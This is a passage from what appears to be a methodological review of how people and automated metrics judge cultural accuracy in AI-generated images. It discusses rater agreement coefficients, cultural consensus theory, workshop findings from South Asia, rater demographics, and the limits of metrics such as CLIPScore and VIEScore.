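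Alpha for how well the picture matched the item ranged from 0.09 in France to 0.58 in India, with an average of about 0.29 across the eight countries. In six of them, alpha was even lower for realism. Training and reference examples don't guarantee the near-perfect agreement that Zhang and colleagues reported for their trained volunteers. The order of the questions may have contributed to the low alphas, because raters scored only pictures that had already passed as plausible for their country. This left out many of the worst pictures and narrowed the spread of scores.

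Reported agreement is far higher on the opening question, at 95 to 100 percent, but this may reflect little agreement beyond chance. Kannen and colleagues conclude that cultural relevance is a relatively objective matter. Their figure appears to count every picture on which at least two of the three raters gave the same answer, and the only possible answers were yes, no and maybe. Raters who answered completely at random would reach such a majority 78 percent of the time. If they said yes to 80 percent of pictures, maybe to 15 percent and no to 5 percent, without looking at any of them, they would reach it 96 percent of the time. Most answers in the study were in fact yes.

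In *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues (2023) had 15 people judge 432 sets of four AI-generated pictures, with three people judging each set. Some prompts named a nationality (Russian, Chinese, Spanish or German), some were written in the corresponding language, and some only added a string of nonsense in that language's letters. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.54 on whether a set looked modern or ancient, 0.39 on traditional or rational, 0.41 on critical or kind, and 0.40 on which of five cultures it came from.

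Two other studies used similar questions but got different figures. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues, 2025) reports very low kappas for buildings, clothes and food in its CultDiff benchmark. *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) found that agreement varied widely by country in CULTIVate, its benchmark of social activities.

The range widened further in 2026. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), three people judged which value orientation each of 60 pictures expressed. Alpha was 0.62 when they took their evidence from the picture itself, but 0.44 when the scenario text determined what evidence to look for. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), which covers the safety and cultural appropriateness of AI responses, alphas run from 0.35 to 0.65 in Taiwan, Pakistan and India, and from 0.91 to 1.00 in Bangladesh and Singapore. In *Pothen*,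 Jiang, Kabir and colleagues (2026) had people check AI models' descriptions of museum objects against the museums' records, and the kappa was 0.77.

| Study | What raters judged | Ratings per item | Coefficient | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nayak and colleagues | Match with prompt and culture, three grades | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.32 |
| Kannen and colleagues | Match with a named item, 1–5 | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.09–0.58 by country |
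| Bayramli and colleagues | Likeness to photographs, match with description, realism, 1–5 | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.07–0.17 by country |
| Ventura and colleagues | Three either-or questions and culture of origin | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.39–0.54 by question |
| Malakouti and colleagues | How well a picture shows an activity, 1–5 | 2 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.15–0.62 by country |
| *Whose Values Are Generated?* | Value orientation of a picture | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.44 and 0.62 |
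| *Pluralis v0.1* | Safety and appropriateness of a response | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35–1.00 by country and language |
| Jiang and colleagues | Match with a museum record, yes or no | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.77 |

The choice of coefficient alone can change an agreement figure considerably, so the last column does not reliably rank the studies. For the overall score in CulturalFrames, Nayak and colleagues report an alpha of 0.36 for all countries together but Fleiss' kappas of only 0.06 to 0.14 for individual countries. Pooling the countries may explain some of the difference. Much of the rest probably arises because Fleiss' kappa treats near misses on the five-point scale as complete disagreements. Malakouti and colleagues report a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.50, but their alphas average only 0.28 for countries in the Global North and 0.35 for those in the Global South.

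A more basic problem with the CultDiff figures is that the three raters in each country often scored different pictures of the same object, because the pictures they saw came from randomly assigned models. Bayramli and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain their low kappas. Nayak and colleagues cite their higher kappas as a sign of a well-designed evaluation, but a comparison with raters who weren't all scoring the same pictures can't establish that.

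### Do factual questions get more agreement?

The museum study had one of the highest figures in the table, and kappa for the culture field alone was 0.89. Its raters answered a factual question, whether the model's answer was compatible with the curators' record, and didn't have to identify an object's culture themselves. Kappa was only 0.63 for titles, because models often added visual descriptions to the museum's short titles and the raters disagreed about whether these still matched.

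If factual questions were enough to produce agreement, the raters in the study by Ventura and colleagues should have agreed best about culture of origin. That question had a known answer, the culture in the prompt. Yet its kappa of 0.40 was about the same as for whether the pictures looked critical or kind, which has no right answer at all. The majority vote matched the intended culture 74.4 percent of the time. (Some of the misses may be the models' fault, since a prompt with a few nonsense letters needn't produce anything recognizably Russian.)

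Raters for *TangPoetryBench* answered an even simpler factual question, whether text from the poem had leaked into the picture. The researchers checked the pictures one by one and found that raters had flagged only 21 of 41 real cases and had raised 12 false alarms. People can miss obvious facts, especially when they have many other things to score.

People can also agree closely on questions that aren't factual. Raters for *Pluralis v0.1* judged whether a response was acceptable and respectful in their own culture, and in Bangladesh and Singapore they agreed almost perfectly.

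A better explanation for some of the high figures is that the raters shared a concrete standard. Jiang's raters had the museum's record, and Zhang's volunteers had their photographs. But a shared standard doesn't always help, since the golden set in CUBE did little to raise agreement among raters in France. In *Pluralis v0.1*, agreement among Korean raters varied with the language of the prompts, with an alpha above 0.9 on English prompts but only about 0.5 on Korean ones. The Korean prompts may have raised harder issues, or people may notice more shades of meaning in their own language.

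### How many raters would be enough?

The usual remedy for disagreement is to average more ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, predicts how much this helps. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula treats each rating as the picture's true score plus an independent error. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the true scores. For a single rating, this share is r, and errors account for the other 1 − r. Averaging k ratings divides the error part by k but doesn't change the true-score part, so the reliability becomes r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to the formula above.

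Alpha can serve as a rough estimate of r. For the 0.32 in CulturalFrames, three ratings give 0.96 / 1.64, or about 0.59, which is much better than a single rating but short of 0.8. Reaching 0.8 would take nine ratings per picture, or 32,733 ratings in total instead of 10,911. By the same calculation, CUBE would need three ratings per picture in India and 41 in France. Panels of three, which most of these studies used, are therefore adequate for some countries and far too small for others, and researchers can't know which without measuring agreement.

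These numbers apply to the score of an individual picture. Comparing models is easier, because each model's average covers hundreds of pictures and many of the errors cancel out. In CulturalFrames, the average score for matching the prompt was 0.85 for OpenAI's GPT-Image and 0.63 for Flux, and random disagreement between raters is very unlikely to have produced a gap that large. With a fixed budget, researchers who only want to rank models usually do better with more pictures and fewer ratings of each. They still need several ratings on some of the pictures to measure agreement.

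Averaging ratings removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater. The hurried workers on Mechanical Turk, as a group, rated generated pictures too highly, so hiring more of them would have made the average more precise but still too high.

Adding raters also doesn't correct an unbalanced pool. Chile's raters in CulturalFrames were 78 percent male. If Chilean men really average 0.68 and women 0.80, a pool with that mix will average about 0.71 however large it grows, while a balanced one would average 0.74.

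The formula also assumes that each picture has one true score and that raters' scores vary around it. Suppose half of the people who know Hindu weddings would give the picture without the fire 0.5, and the other half would give it 0. With enough ratings, the average will reliably be close to 0.25, a score that none of them would give.

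## Whether disagreement is error, ignorance or a difference of view

Suppose one rater gives the Hindu wedding picture 0 and another gives it 0.5. Whether the average, 0.25, is a sensible score depends on why they disagree. One of them may have clicked without looking. They may have understood the question differently, since "central to the scene" could mean central to the ceremony or central to the photograph. One may not know that couples take their vows before a fire. Or both may know the ceremony well and still disagree about whether a picture of it has to show the fire.

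The two scores look the same in all four cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

| Cause of the split | Evidence that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater fails attention checks, rushes, or scores the same picture differently a week later | Screen raters, pay for enough time, average more ratings |
| An unclear question | Agreement rises with new wording, or raters' explanations show that they answered different questions | Rewrite the question and say what the picture is for |
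| Lack of knowledge | The split closes once raters see a photograph or learn a fact | Recruit people who know the culture, and let others answer "unsure" |
| Real difference | Raters understand the question, know the facts and repeat their scores, but still disagree | Report both views and say how any final score combines them |

Some projects look for careless raters by checking who differs most from the majority. This will catch people who click at random, but it will also remove a knowledgeable minority, and the agreement coefficient will rise in both cases.

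### Estimating knowledge without an answer key

Anthropologists have long faced a similar problem in fieldwork, where they ask people questions without knowing the answers themselves and get conflicting replies. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed how to estimate both the correct answers and each person's knowledge from the pattern of agreement alone. In their example, tennis players tend to give the same answers to questions about the game because they know the same facts, while the answers of people who don't play vary more.

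Cultural consensus theory assumes that one answer key applies to everybody, that people answer independently of one another, and that the questions are equally hard. A person's competence is the probability that they know the answer to a question. When they don't know it, they guess among the possible answers. Someone with a competence of 0.7 who faces five options therefore has a 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 0.76 probability of answering correctly.

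Now take two people, i and j. With probability DᵢDⱼ they both know the answer, and then they are certain to match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match with probability 1/L. The share of questions on which they match, M, should therefore be

M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

Rearranging this gives their agreement corrected for guessing:

(LM − 1) / (L − 1) = DᵢDⱼ

So if both people share one key, their corrected agreement equals the product of their competences.

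Suppose that raters A, B and C each say whether a long series of pictures shows a correct Hindu wedding, yes or no. A and B match on 78 percent of the pictures, A and C on 74 percent, and B and C on 71 percent. With two options the correction is 2M − 1, which gives 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. There are three equations and three unknowns. Multiplying the first two agreements and dividing by the third leaves A's competence squared:

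0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64

A's competence is therefore 0.8, B's is 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7, and C's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. The calculation doesn't require knowing which weddings were correct. With more raters there are more equations than unknowns, and software finds the competences that fit the equations best.

The competences then help to determine which answers are right. Counting correct guesses, A is right 90 percent of the time, B 85 percent and C 80 percent. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and only C dissents, the majority answer has a 93 percent chance of being right. If only A dissents, the chance falls to 72 percent, although a plain majority vote would treat the two cases alike.

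Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the inferred answer key was wrong on only one question. The method records a mistake as the right answer when most people share it, and on that question most of the students believed that the star of *Spartacus* was an actor named Burton, when it was Kirk Douglas.

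Small groups can be enough if their members know the subject. Romney and colleagues calculated that, with an average competence of 0.7, nine people could answer 95 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions with at least 99 percent confidence. With an average competence of 0.5, it would take 23 people.

### Testing for a single key

When the assumption of a single key fails, the data will usually show it. The corrected agreements form a square table with a row and a column for each person. If there is one key, each entry is the row person's competence times the column person's, apart from chance variation, so a single list of competences generates the whole table. The first eigenvalue measures how much of the table one such list accounts for, the second measures how much a second list adds, and so on. Under a single key, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and all the competences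 should be positive. For the students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

Romney and colleagues then applied the test to interviews from a Guatemalan town, where people had sorted 27 diseases by whether they are contagious and by whether they need "hot" or "cold" remedies. For contagion, the first factor accounted for 69 percent of the variation among 24 people and the second for 8 percent, and average competence was 0.82. For remedies, the factors accounted for 23 and 20 percent, and 11 of the 23 people had negative scores on the first factor. That could have meant there were two groups with opposite beliefs, so the researchers reran the analysis on the 12 people with positive scores. The factors then accounted for 24 and 22 percent. The researchers concluded that people in the town had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies, although averaging the answers would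 still have given every disease a "hotness" score.

A failed test is therefore ambiguous. Romney and colleagues allow that the culture may have no shared beliefs on the topic, that the people asked may not share the relevant knowledge, or that something else may have gone wrong. Careless answers or a questionnaire that mixes unrelated subjects can weaken the first factor. The failure is a good reason to stop reporting one answer per question, but retests or interviews are needed to find out whether people really hold different views.

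A group can pass the eigenvalue test and still share beliefs that are medically wrong. *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* reports a first eigenvalue 5.9 times the second among traditional birth attendants and lay women, slightly higher than the students' ratio. The researchers were looking for beliefs about bleeding after childbirth that might lead families to recognize danger late and delay seeking care.

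### Allowing for several keys

*Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) allows groups of people to hold different keys. Agreement between two people is then a product of three numbers: how closely the first person's answers follow their own group's key, how closely the second person's answers follow theirs, and how closely the two keys resemble each other. For A and B, the first two numbers are again 0.8 and 0.7. If their keys correlate at only 0.25, their agreement drops from 0.56 to 0.14, although each knows their own tradition as well as before. Low agreement therefore doesn't imply ignorance under this model. The number of large eigenvalues suggests how many keys there are.

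The same model estimates people's habits in using a scale, such as scoring everything high or keeping to the middle. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) presents a version for ordered ratings, which most image studies collect. These habits matter for the wedding picture because a person who gives 0.5 where another gives 0 may have the same opinion of the missing fire but score more generously.

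Anders and colleagues simplify by placing each person in exactly one group. In *When there is more than one answer key*, Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues point out that people acquire cultural knowledge from personal experience, informal learning and schooling, and may draw on each to a different degree. Someone rating wedding pictures might know one version of a wedding from family ceremonies and another from films.

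Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, let the data determine the number of groups. They also describe each item with numbers from a pretrained neural network, so that a group's answers about some items help predict its answers about similar ones. In one of their examples, some people associate leadership with authority and decisiveness and others with including everyone in decisions, so a single "correct" rating of a leader would misrepresent both views.

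These methods need data that image studies seldom collect. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) notes that consensus models can't be applied to a single question, because they compare people across many questions on one topic. In CulturalFrames, each person rated only about 28 pictures. If the researchers distributed the pictures at random, two raters from the same country would have had just one or two in common on average, far too few to estimate anyone's competence. Having ten people all rate the same forty pictures would work better.

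### What people look for in pictures of their own culture

A consensus model is used to find the answers to a given question. Qadri and colleagues wanted to know what questions people were asking themselves when they looked at a picture. Their "thick evaluation" is named after the distinction between thin and thick description, which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous. A thin description of a wink records that one eye closed, while a thick description explains whether the person was flirting, conspiring or making fun of somebody else's wink. Qadri and colleagues consider most tests of cultural images thin, because they check which objects appear and ignore what the scene would mean to the people it depicts.

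Qadri and colleagues held workshops of about four hours each with eleven people in Sri Lanka, eleven in Pakistan and fifteen in India. They sorted what the participants said into five dimensions.

Incorrectness concerns things with one physical original, such as Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower. Missingness is the absence of things that people expect to see. A Sri Lankan participant said that the pictures never included beaches, although the country is an island. Specificity is whether details belong to the right region or community. An Indian participant could tell that the saris in one picture were in a northern style rather than a Marathi one.

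Coherence is whether the parts of a picture fit together. In a scene meant to show the Sinhalese new year, the clothes looked Tamil and the lanterns Chinese. Another picture showed people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, and a participant said people never do that. Connotation is what a picture implies. Many Pakistani men have beards, but in one set of pictures everyone did, and participants thought this reinforced a Western stereotype.

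Some low agreement in other studies may come from raters judging different things. If a form asks only how well a picture represents a culture, one rater can judge the accuracy of a building while another judges the impression the scene gives of the country. Their scores could then differ even if they don't disagree about anything. Separate questions for the five dimensions would remove this problem, though raters could still disagree about what a detail such as a beard implies.

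### Three details that people could dispute

Participants had trouble getting the model to produce a correct picture of the Lotus Tower. If two raters disagreed about whether a picture was correct, the likely cause would be carelessness or lack of knowledge, and a photograph would probably settle it. Any remaining disagreement would be about how to interpret the question, such as whether a stylized drawing counts. Two people who had seen the tower would be unlikely to hold different cultural views about its shape.

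Disagreement about head coverings in Punjab is harder to classify, because a split score could come from ignorance, an unclear question or a real difference of view. An Indian participant said that covering the head used to be part of Punjabi culture, and that the participant's mother and grandmother did it, but that no woman does it now, even in the villages. This sounds like a factual claim that a survey could check. One person's experience of some villages is weak evidence about a whole region, and a rater from another district might honestly report the opposite. The question is also unclear, because a prompt for "a Punjabi woman" doesn't give a year. Even if the raters settled both points, one might want the picture to show a tradition and another might want it to show the present. Researchers would have to ask about the facts and the period before they could call the disagreement a difference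 of view.

Participants in the Pakistani workshop discussed whether city scenes should include electricity poles, which everybody knew were there. One participant asked whether they wanted the pictures to be "very clean" and decided that always leaving out such things would be inaccurate. Another said that officials and ambassadors would want the best possible image of the country, while people like those in the room wanted the stray cats and the poles. No photograph can settle this, so it is the clearest difference of view among the three cases. Even here, a question that stated the picture's purpose would help. Two people who disagree about "a street in Lahore" might agree that a tourist brochure can leave the poles out and a news illustration can't, but they could still disagree about what a model should draw when the user doesn't say what the picture is for.

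### Why discussion changed people's judgments

Workshop participants shared information with each other. One said that people in Skardu, in northern Pakistan, celebrate the holiday of Nauroz for ten days and hold contests to see whose egg breaks. Another knew it as a gathering with music and sports. A third had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. Before this conversation, the three might have given very different scores to a picture of a Nauroz egg contest, even though all of them would have met a requirement that raters be Pakistani.

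Through discussion, people also learned that they had been judging different things. One participant defended pictures of Pakistani women in traditional clothes, saying that a picture should represent the culture rather than a small minority. Another replied that all four pictures showed the same thing, and that one of them could show a woman from a more modern setting. The first participant was concerned with what a typical picture should look like, and the second with the variety of the set. A model could satisfy both by changing one of the four pictures. Separate scores for each picture would have shown only that the participants disagreed.

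Qadri and colleagues distinguish gaps in knowledge from what they call ontological disagreements, about what an image represents and what it ought to represent. They report that discussion exposed these disagreements and helped resolve some of them, partly because participants' goals were still forming. Participants were reacting to films and news that had shown their countries as backward, and to one another's reasons for wanting something different.

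A drawback of discussion is that people who have just spent four hours together no longer give independent answers, which consensus theory requires. Their later agreement may reflect new facts or better arguments, but it may also reflect the confidence of whoever spoke most. Researchers could partly separate these influences by collecting private scores at the start, again after sharing only facts, and again after the discussion. A disagreement that ends when people learn the facts was probably due to ignorance, but one that ends only after the discussion is harder to interpret. Qadri and colleagues collected individual comments before the workshops, which protects first impressions, but they studied themes in what people said and did not measure how often scores changed.

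Even in discussion, several participants could explain why a picture was wrong only by saying "there's a vibe" or "there's an energy". They were responding to details such as how people sit in a particular place, which birds fly over a certain mosque, or the potholes in a street. Rules of conduct are especially hard to list in advance because people tend to notice them when somebody breaks them. Few people would think to write "no boats at the gurdwara" as a criterion until they had seen a picture with boats. This limits what rubrics can cover, even when communities write them.

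A rater who can't give a reason is hard to tell apart from one who wasn't paying attention. But if several people from the same place independently object to the same picture, they are probably responding to something real. Consensus theory is useful because it uses only people's answers, not their explanations.

### Who does the rating

Participants in the South Asian workshops expected outsiders to mistake stereotypes for accurate pictures, and one admitted to having a biased view of Africa. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of such mistakes in more than 65,000 annotations. The study used real photographs and generated pictures of six things found everywhere: bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. Three people judged each item, one in Africa, one in Europe and one in Southeast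 Asia. In one task, the annotators said which regions had objects and backgrounds like those in the picture.

People were more likely than outsiders to recognize real photographs of their own region as representative. Many of these photographs showed ordinary things, such as a plain bag, with little to identify the place. Results for generated pictures were more mixed, but outsiders were often more willing to accept stereotypes, including rural scenes for Africa and Southeast Asia and plates of meat and potatoes for Europe. In a follow-up survey, a rater in Southeast Asia associated Europe with places that look "classy or elegant", and a rater in Europe looked for undeveloped houses in pictures of Africa.

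Outsiders who have seen the same films and news photographs will tend to make the same mistakes, rather than guess at random as consensus theory assumes. Averaging can't remove these shared mistakes, and if outsiders outnumber locals, a consensus model could even rate the outsiders as more competent. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) similarly warn in *Carefully Considering Culture* that high "competence" in their analysis of language models means only that a model's answers are close to the majority pattern.

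Hall and colleagues recommend using raters from inside and outside a region, because a picture that outsiders accept and locals reject may well be a stereotype. But their categories are so broad that a rater in one African country would count as a local for another, though they may know little about daily life there. One survey question was also unclear. Some raters relied on personal experience, while at least one looked pictures up on Google. The researchers advise telling raters whether to use outside sources, and whether to apply a given definition or their own interpretation.

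In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied raters' backgrounds in more detail. Their DIVE dataset contains 1,000 pictures with the prompts that produced them, taken from a contest to make image models generate harmful content. The 637 raters fall into 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. Each picture received ratings from people in 20 to 30 of these groups.

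The overall agreement coefficient was 0.24, even after the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. Obvious carelessness therefore can't explain most of the disagreement. But the researchers chose the pictures because they had divided earlier raters, so the figure is a poor guide to how much people would disagree over an ordinary set.

Raters' backgrounds made a real but small difference on average. Women were more likely than men to give the higher harm score, with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, and only 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. These raters were scoring how harmful they personally found the picture. When they scored how harmful others would find it, the first two probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53. Asking raters only "Is this harmful?" would leave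 each of them to choose which of the two questions to answer, and would blur the difference between the groups.

Rastogi and colleagues also divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else. Most ratios were close to 1, so people agreed with members of their own group about as much as with outsiders. The highest ratio was 1.39, for the youngest Black raters. If their agreement with outsiders was near the overall 0.24, their agreement with each other would be only about 0.33. Most of the disagreement is therefore between people of the same gender, age and ethnicity, and a researcher who assumed each group had one view would be wrong about many of its members.

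Small average differences can still change decisions about particular pictures. The researchers simulated a common procedure in which five people rate a picture and it is marked unsafe if their average exceeds some threshold. They drew the five from one ethnic group, then from everybody else, and repeated this 100 times. Of the 450 pictures that concerned bias, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 (about 6 percent) that panels drawn from everybody else were likely to pass.

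The raters from the earlier contest, who had training in safety policy, also passed many pictures in the bias category that the DIVE raters found harmful. Rastogi and colleagues don't know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of those backgrounds, or establish that training is no substitute for experience.

### Keeping the spread of ratings

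Hall and colleagues advise against majority votes, which reduce a split among raters to a yes or no. Panels usually have three raters. If 30 percent of the people who know a culture would object to a picture, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will still approve it 78 percent of the time, and the published result will not show any objection. An average keeps slightly more information, but a picture that everyone finds mediocre can get the same average as one that offends half the raters and delights the rest. A developer would want to deal with those two pictures differently.

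The spread can also reveal faults in a model that averages miss. Pothugunta and Lalor compared ten language models with people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll of beliefs. In the five more ethnically diverse countries, the models' consensus answers on religious values matched the human consensus on every question. But the models agreed with one another more than the people did, and the first factor accounted for 17 percentage points more of the variation in their answers. They had the typical answer right and understated how much people differ. (Ten models with six prompts each are not a sample of a population, so the size of the gap means less than its direction.)

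One objection to publishing only the spread of ratings is that someone eventually has to make a decision. A company has to choose which of two models to release, a filter has to block a picture or let it through, and a leaderboard has to rank something first. The spread doesn't settle any of these choices, so the next person to use the data will probably take the average without thinking much about it.

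Another objection is that three ratings give a very poor estimate of spread. In the example above, a panel of three would include no objector 34 percent of the time. When it did include one, nobody could tell whether that person spoke for a third of the community or had clicked the wrong button. Keeping every rating preserves mistakes along with opinions, so it makes most sense after researchers have screened for carelessness and fixed the question, and with larger panels on at least some of the pictures.

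The need for a decision can justify computing a single score, but it does little to justify discarding the ratings behind it. Suppose one model scores 0.70 with everyone in a community, while another scores 0.90 with three-quarters of the community and 0.30 with the rest. The second has the higher average, at 0.75, and would rank above the first on most leaderboards. A school choosing pictures for a textbook might still prefer the first, because it does much better with the group that is served worst. The average and the worst-served group's score are both single scores, and the ratings alone can't show which is the right one to use. But if only the averages are published, the school can't compare the models by how well they serve the worst-served group.

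## Where automated scores fail on culture

Because an automated metric can repeat the same mistake every time, researchers check its scores against ratings from people who know the culture.

### How a repeatable score goes wrong

One cause is thin training data. Rege and colleagues point out that LAION-2B, a web collection used to train several versions of CLIP, leans heavily toward America and Europe. A model trained on few pictures of a festival has little basis for telling a correct picture from one that is slightly wrong. Larger models make such mistakes too. When asked to explain its scores as a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash described a picture of Chuseok, a Korean festival, as accurately Chinese.

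The metric and the image model may also have learned from the same pictures. Rege and colleagues suspect that CLIP models trained on LAION-2B overrate Stable Diffusion because it was trained on LAION-2B too. One of their scores measures how well a picture matches an object's name, category and country. With the LAION-2B version of CLIP, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.240 and the newer FLUX.1 scored 0.218, although people rated FLUX.1 slightly higher. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 also scored higher with two scoring models trained on other collections, so shared data can't be the whole explanation.

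Many metrics check only what the prompt states. TIFA, for example, uses a language model to turn the prompt into questions, which a second model answers from the picture. Those questions would probably not cover the missing fire at the Hindu wedding. In CulturalFrames, 31 percent of the less-than-perfect ratings for matching the prompt and its cultural context were due only to things the prompt left unstated, which even a flawless check of the prompt would miss.

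A metric that checks only for what the prompt requested misses more in some countries than in others. Nayak and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned things the prompt had asked for, compared with only about a third in Japan and Iran. Such a metric would therefore miss more of the Japanese and Iranian complaints, and could make a model's performance look more even across countries than it is.

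Other metrics give higher scores to attractive pictures. HPSv2 is a version of CLIP trained further on people's choices between pairs of pictures, and those choices often depend on image quality. In CulturalFrames, however, raters' overall scores correlated more strongly with how well the picture matched the prompt (0.68) than with image quality (0.45).

A metric can also give an image a high score for containing anything the model associates with a country. Some researchers have scored pictures by using CLIP-style models to compare each one with a sentence saying that it is culturally relevant to a country such as Ghana. When Rege and colleagues tried this, the scores barely correlated with people's ratings of how closely the picture resembled the real object (−0.04 to 0.11). A flag worked into a garment could plausibly raise such a score, although Zhang's raters counted it as a fault.

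*Exposing Blindspots* found that CLIPScore, an automated metric, rose slightly while human ratings fell sharply. The researchers had five image-editing models alter pictures five times in a row, each time instructing them to make the picture represent a given subject in a given country. Seventeen people with inside knowledge of the countries then compared the original with the first, third and fifth edits, each rating only pictures of their own country. Their combined score for image quality and cultural representation fell by more than 40 percent on average, while CLIPScore rose by less than 1 percent. For FLUX.1's pictures of the United States, the human score fell 69 percent, to 1.35 out of 5, while CLIPScore rose 1.8 percent.

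Across the whole study, CLIPScore still had a correlation of 0.42 with the human score, so a moderate correlation doesn't guarantee that a metric will detect when pictures get worse. An automated score for visual appeal correlated more strongly, at 0.78. But half of the human score was based on image quality, and the appeal score often stayed above 3 when the human score had dropped to 1.

### Seven metrics against the CulturalFrames ratings

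Nayak and colleagues compared seven metrics with their human raters using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the pictures in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. UnifiedReward, an open model trained on human ratings and preferences, had the highest correlation with the raters on how well a picture matched the prompt and its cultural context, at 0.31. VIEScore, in which GPT-4o explains its reasoning and gives a score, reached 0.30. The correlation between human raters was 0.38.

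VIEScore's overall scores came closest to human ratings, with an agreement of 0.31, compared with 0.42 between humans. Agreement was lowest on image quality, where UnifiedReward reached only 0.17 and DeQA, a model trained to judge image quality, was close to zero. Missing cultural knowledge therefore can't be the only problem, since the metrics' scores also differed from human ratings of flaws such as distorted objects.

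The researchers also checked whether VIEScore gave low scores for the right reasons. For pictures in which at least two raters had explained a fault, they used four language models to grade how well VIEScore's explanation matched the raters' explanations. The average grade was 2.19 out of 5. The researchers reviewed 100 of these grades by hand and found them consistent.

They then gave GPT-4o instructions based on the guidelines for human raters, which distinguish what the prompt states from what the culture leads one to expect. The correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.32, and the match between explanations rose from 2.19 to 2.37. The gain in correlation was statistically significant but very small, so unclear instructions seem to explain little of the gap.

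Training made more difference. The correlation rose from 0.17 for UnifiedReward's base model to 0.31 after it was trained to judge images, although the training didn't focus on culture. The model may have learned how people generally score pictures without learning much about weddings or festivals.

One of the study's findings depends on a weak metric. Nayak and colleagues had a language model add missing cultural details, such as objects, family members and settings, to the 200 prompts with the lowest scores. The average VIEScore for the resulting pictures rose from 7.3 to 8.4 out of 10. They present this as an improvement but report no human ratings of the new pictures. The additions may well have helped, but a metric with a correlation of 0.30 is weak evidence that they did.

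### How high could the correlation go?

A correlation of 0.31 looks poor on its own and nearly human next to 0.38. Both impressions are misleading, because the ratings are noisy. Even a metric that perfectly captured the average opinion of everyone who knows a culture would not correlate perfectly with one person's ratings. The attenuation formula gives the size of this effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the ratings)

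Random errors in the ratings lower their correlation with the metric. The errors are unrelated to the metric, so they don't change how far the metric and the ratings vary together, but they make the ratings more spread out. If the ratings have reliability R, meaning that the pictures' true scores account for a share R of the variance, their standard deviation is 1/√R times what it would be without errors. Correlation divides by the standard deviation, so it is multiplied by √R. Random errors in the metric have the same effect.

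Two people's ratings reflect the same true score but have unrelated errors, so the correlation between them, here 0.38, estimates the reliability of a single rater. A perfectly repeatable metric has a reliability of 1, so its correlation with one person's ratings can be at most √0.38, or about 0.62. A correlation of 0.31 is about half that maximum.

A metric could exceed the human figure of 0.38, because that figure contains the random errors of two people, while a repeatable metric adds none. A metric that reached 0.38 would have a true correlation of about 0.62 with the raters' shared judgement. It would perform as well as one noisy rater and would still often be wrong.

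Nayak and colleagues don't specify whether their comparison used single ratings or the average of each picture's three. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging three ratings would increase reliability from 0.38 to 0.65 and raise the ceiling to about 0.80. The metric's 0.31 would then be only 39 percent of that ceiling.

These figures are approximate. The formula is for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations, and the raters used only three grades, which produces many ties. GPT-4o's scores may also vary from one run to the next, which would lower VIEScore's ceiling. Finally, the formula counts every difference between raters as error, even real disagreements.

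Noise also makes metrics harder to tell apart. With a ceiling of 0.62, two metrics whose true correlations are 0.5 and 0.6 would appear as 0.31 and 0.37. In a small study, chance could easily reverse their order.

### Metrics built for culture

Some researchers have tried to build cultural knowledge into automated metrics. The metric in *Exposing Blindspots* retrieves text from Wikipedia, has a small language model write yes-or-no questions from it, and has a vision-language model answer them from the picture. Its scores fell with each edit, as the human scores did. On average, it agreed with people on the best picture 73.8 percent of the time and on the worst picture 83.7 percent of the time.

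These figures are less impressive than they look. Pictures generally got worse with each edit, so a rule that always called the original best and the fifth edit worst would also match people often, without using any cultural knowledge. The study's detailed tables also give lower figures, averaging about 48 percent for the best picture and 67 percent for the worst. These lower figures may count only cases where both sides chose the original as best or the fifth edit as worst.

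Rege and colleagues instead scored how much a model relies on help in the prompt. If a prompt with only the word "banku" produces something close to the model's pictures of dumplings in general, the model has probably learned what kind of thing banku is. If the picture changes completely when the prompt adds "dumpling", it probably hasn't. These scores don't require photographs of the real object. A related score compares the picture with two texts, one giving the object's name and the other its category and country, and averages the results.

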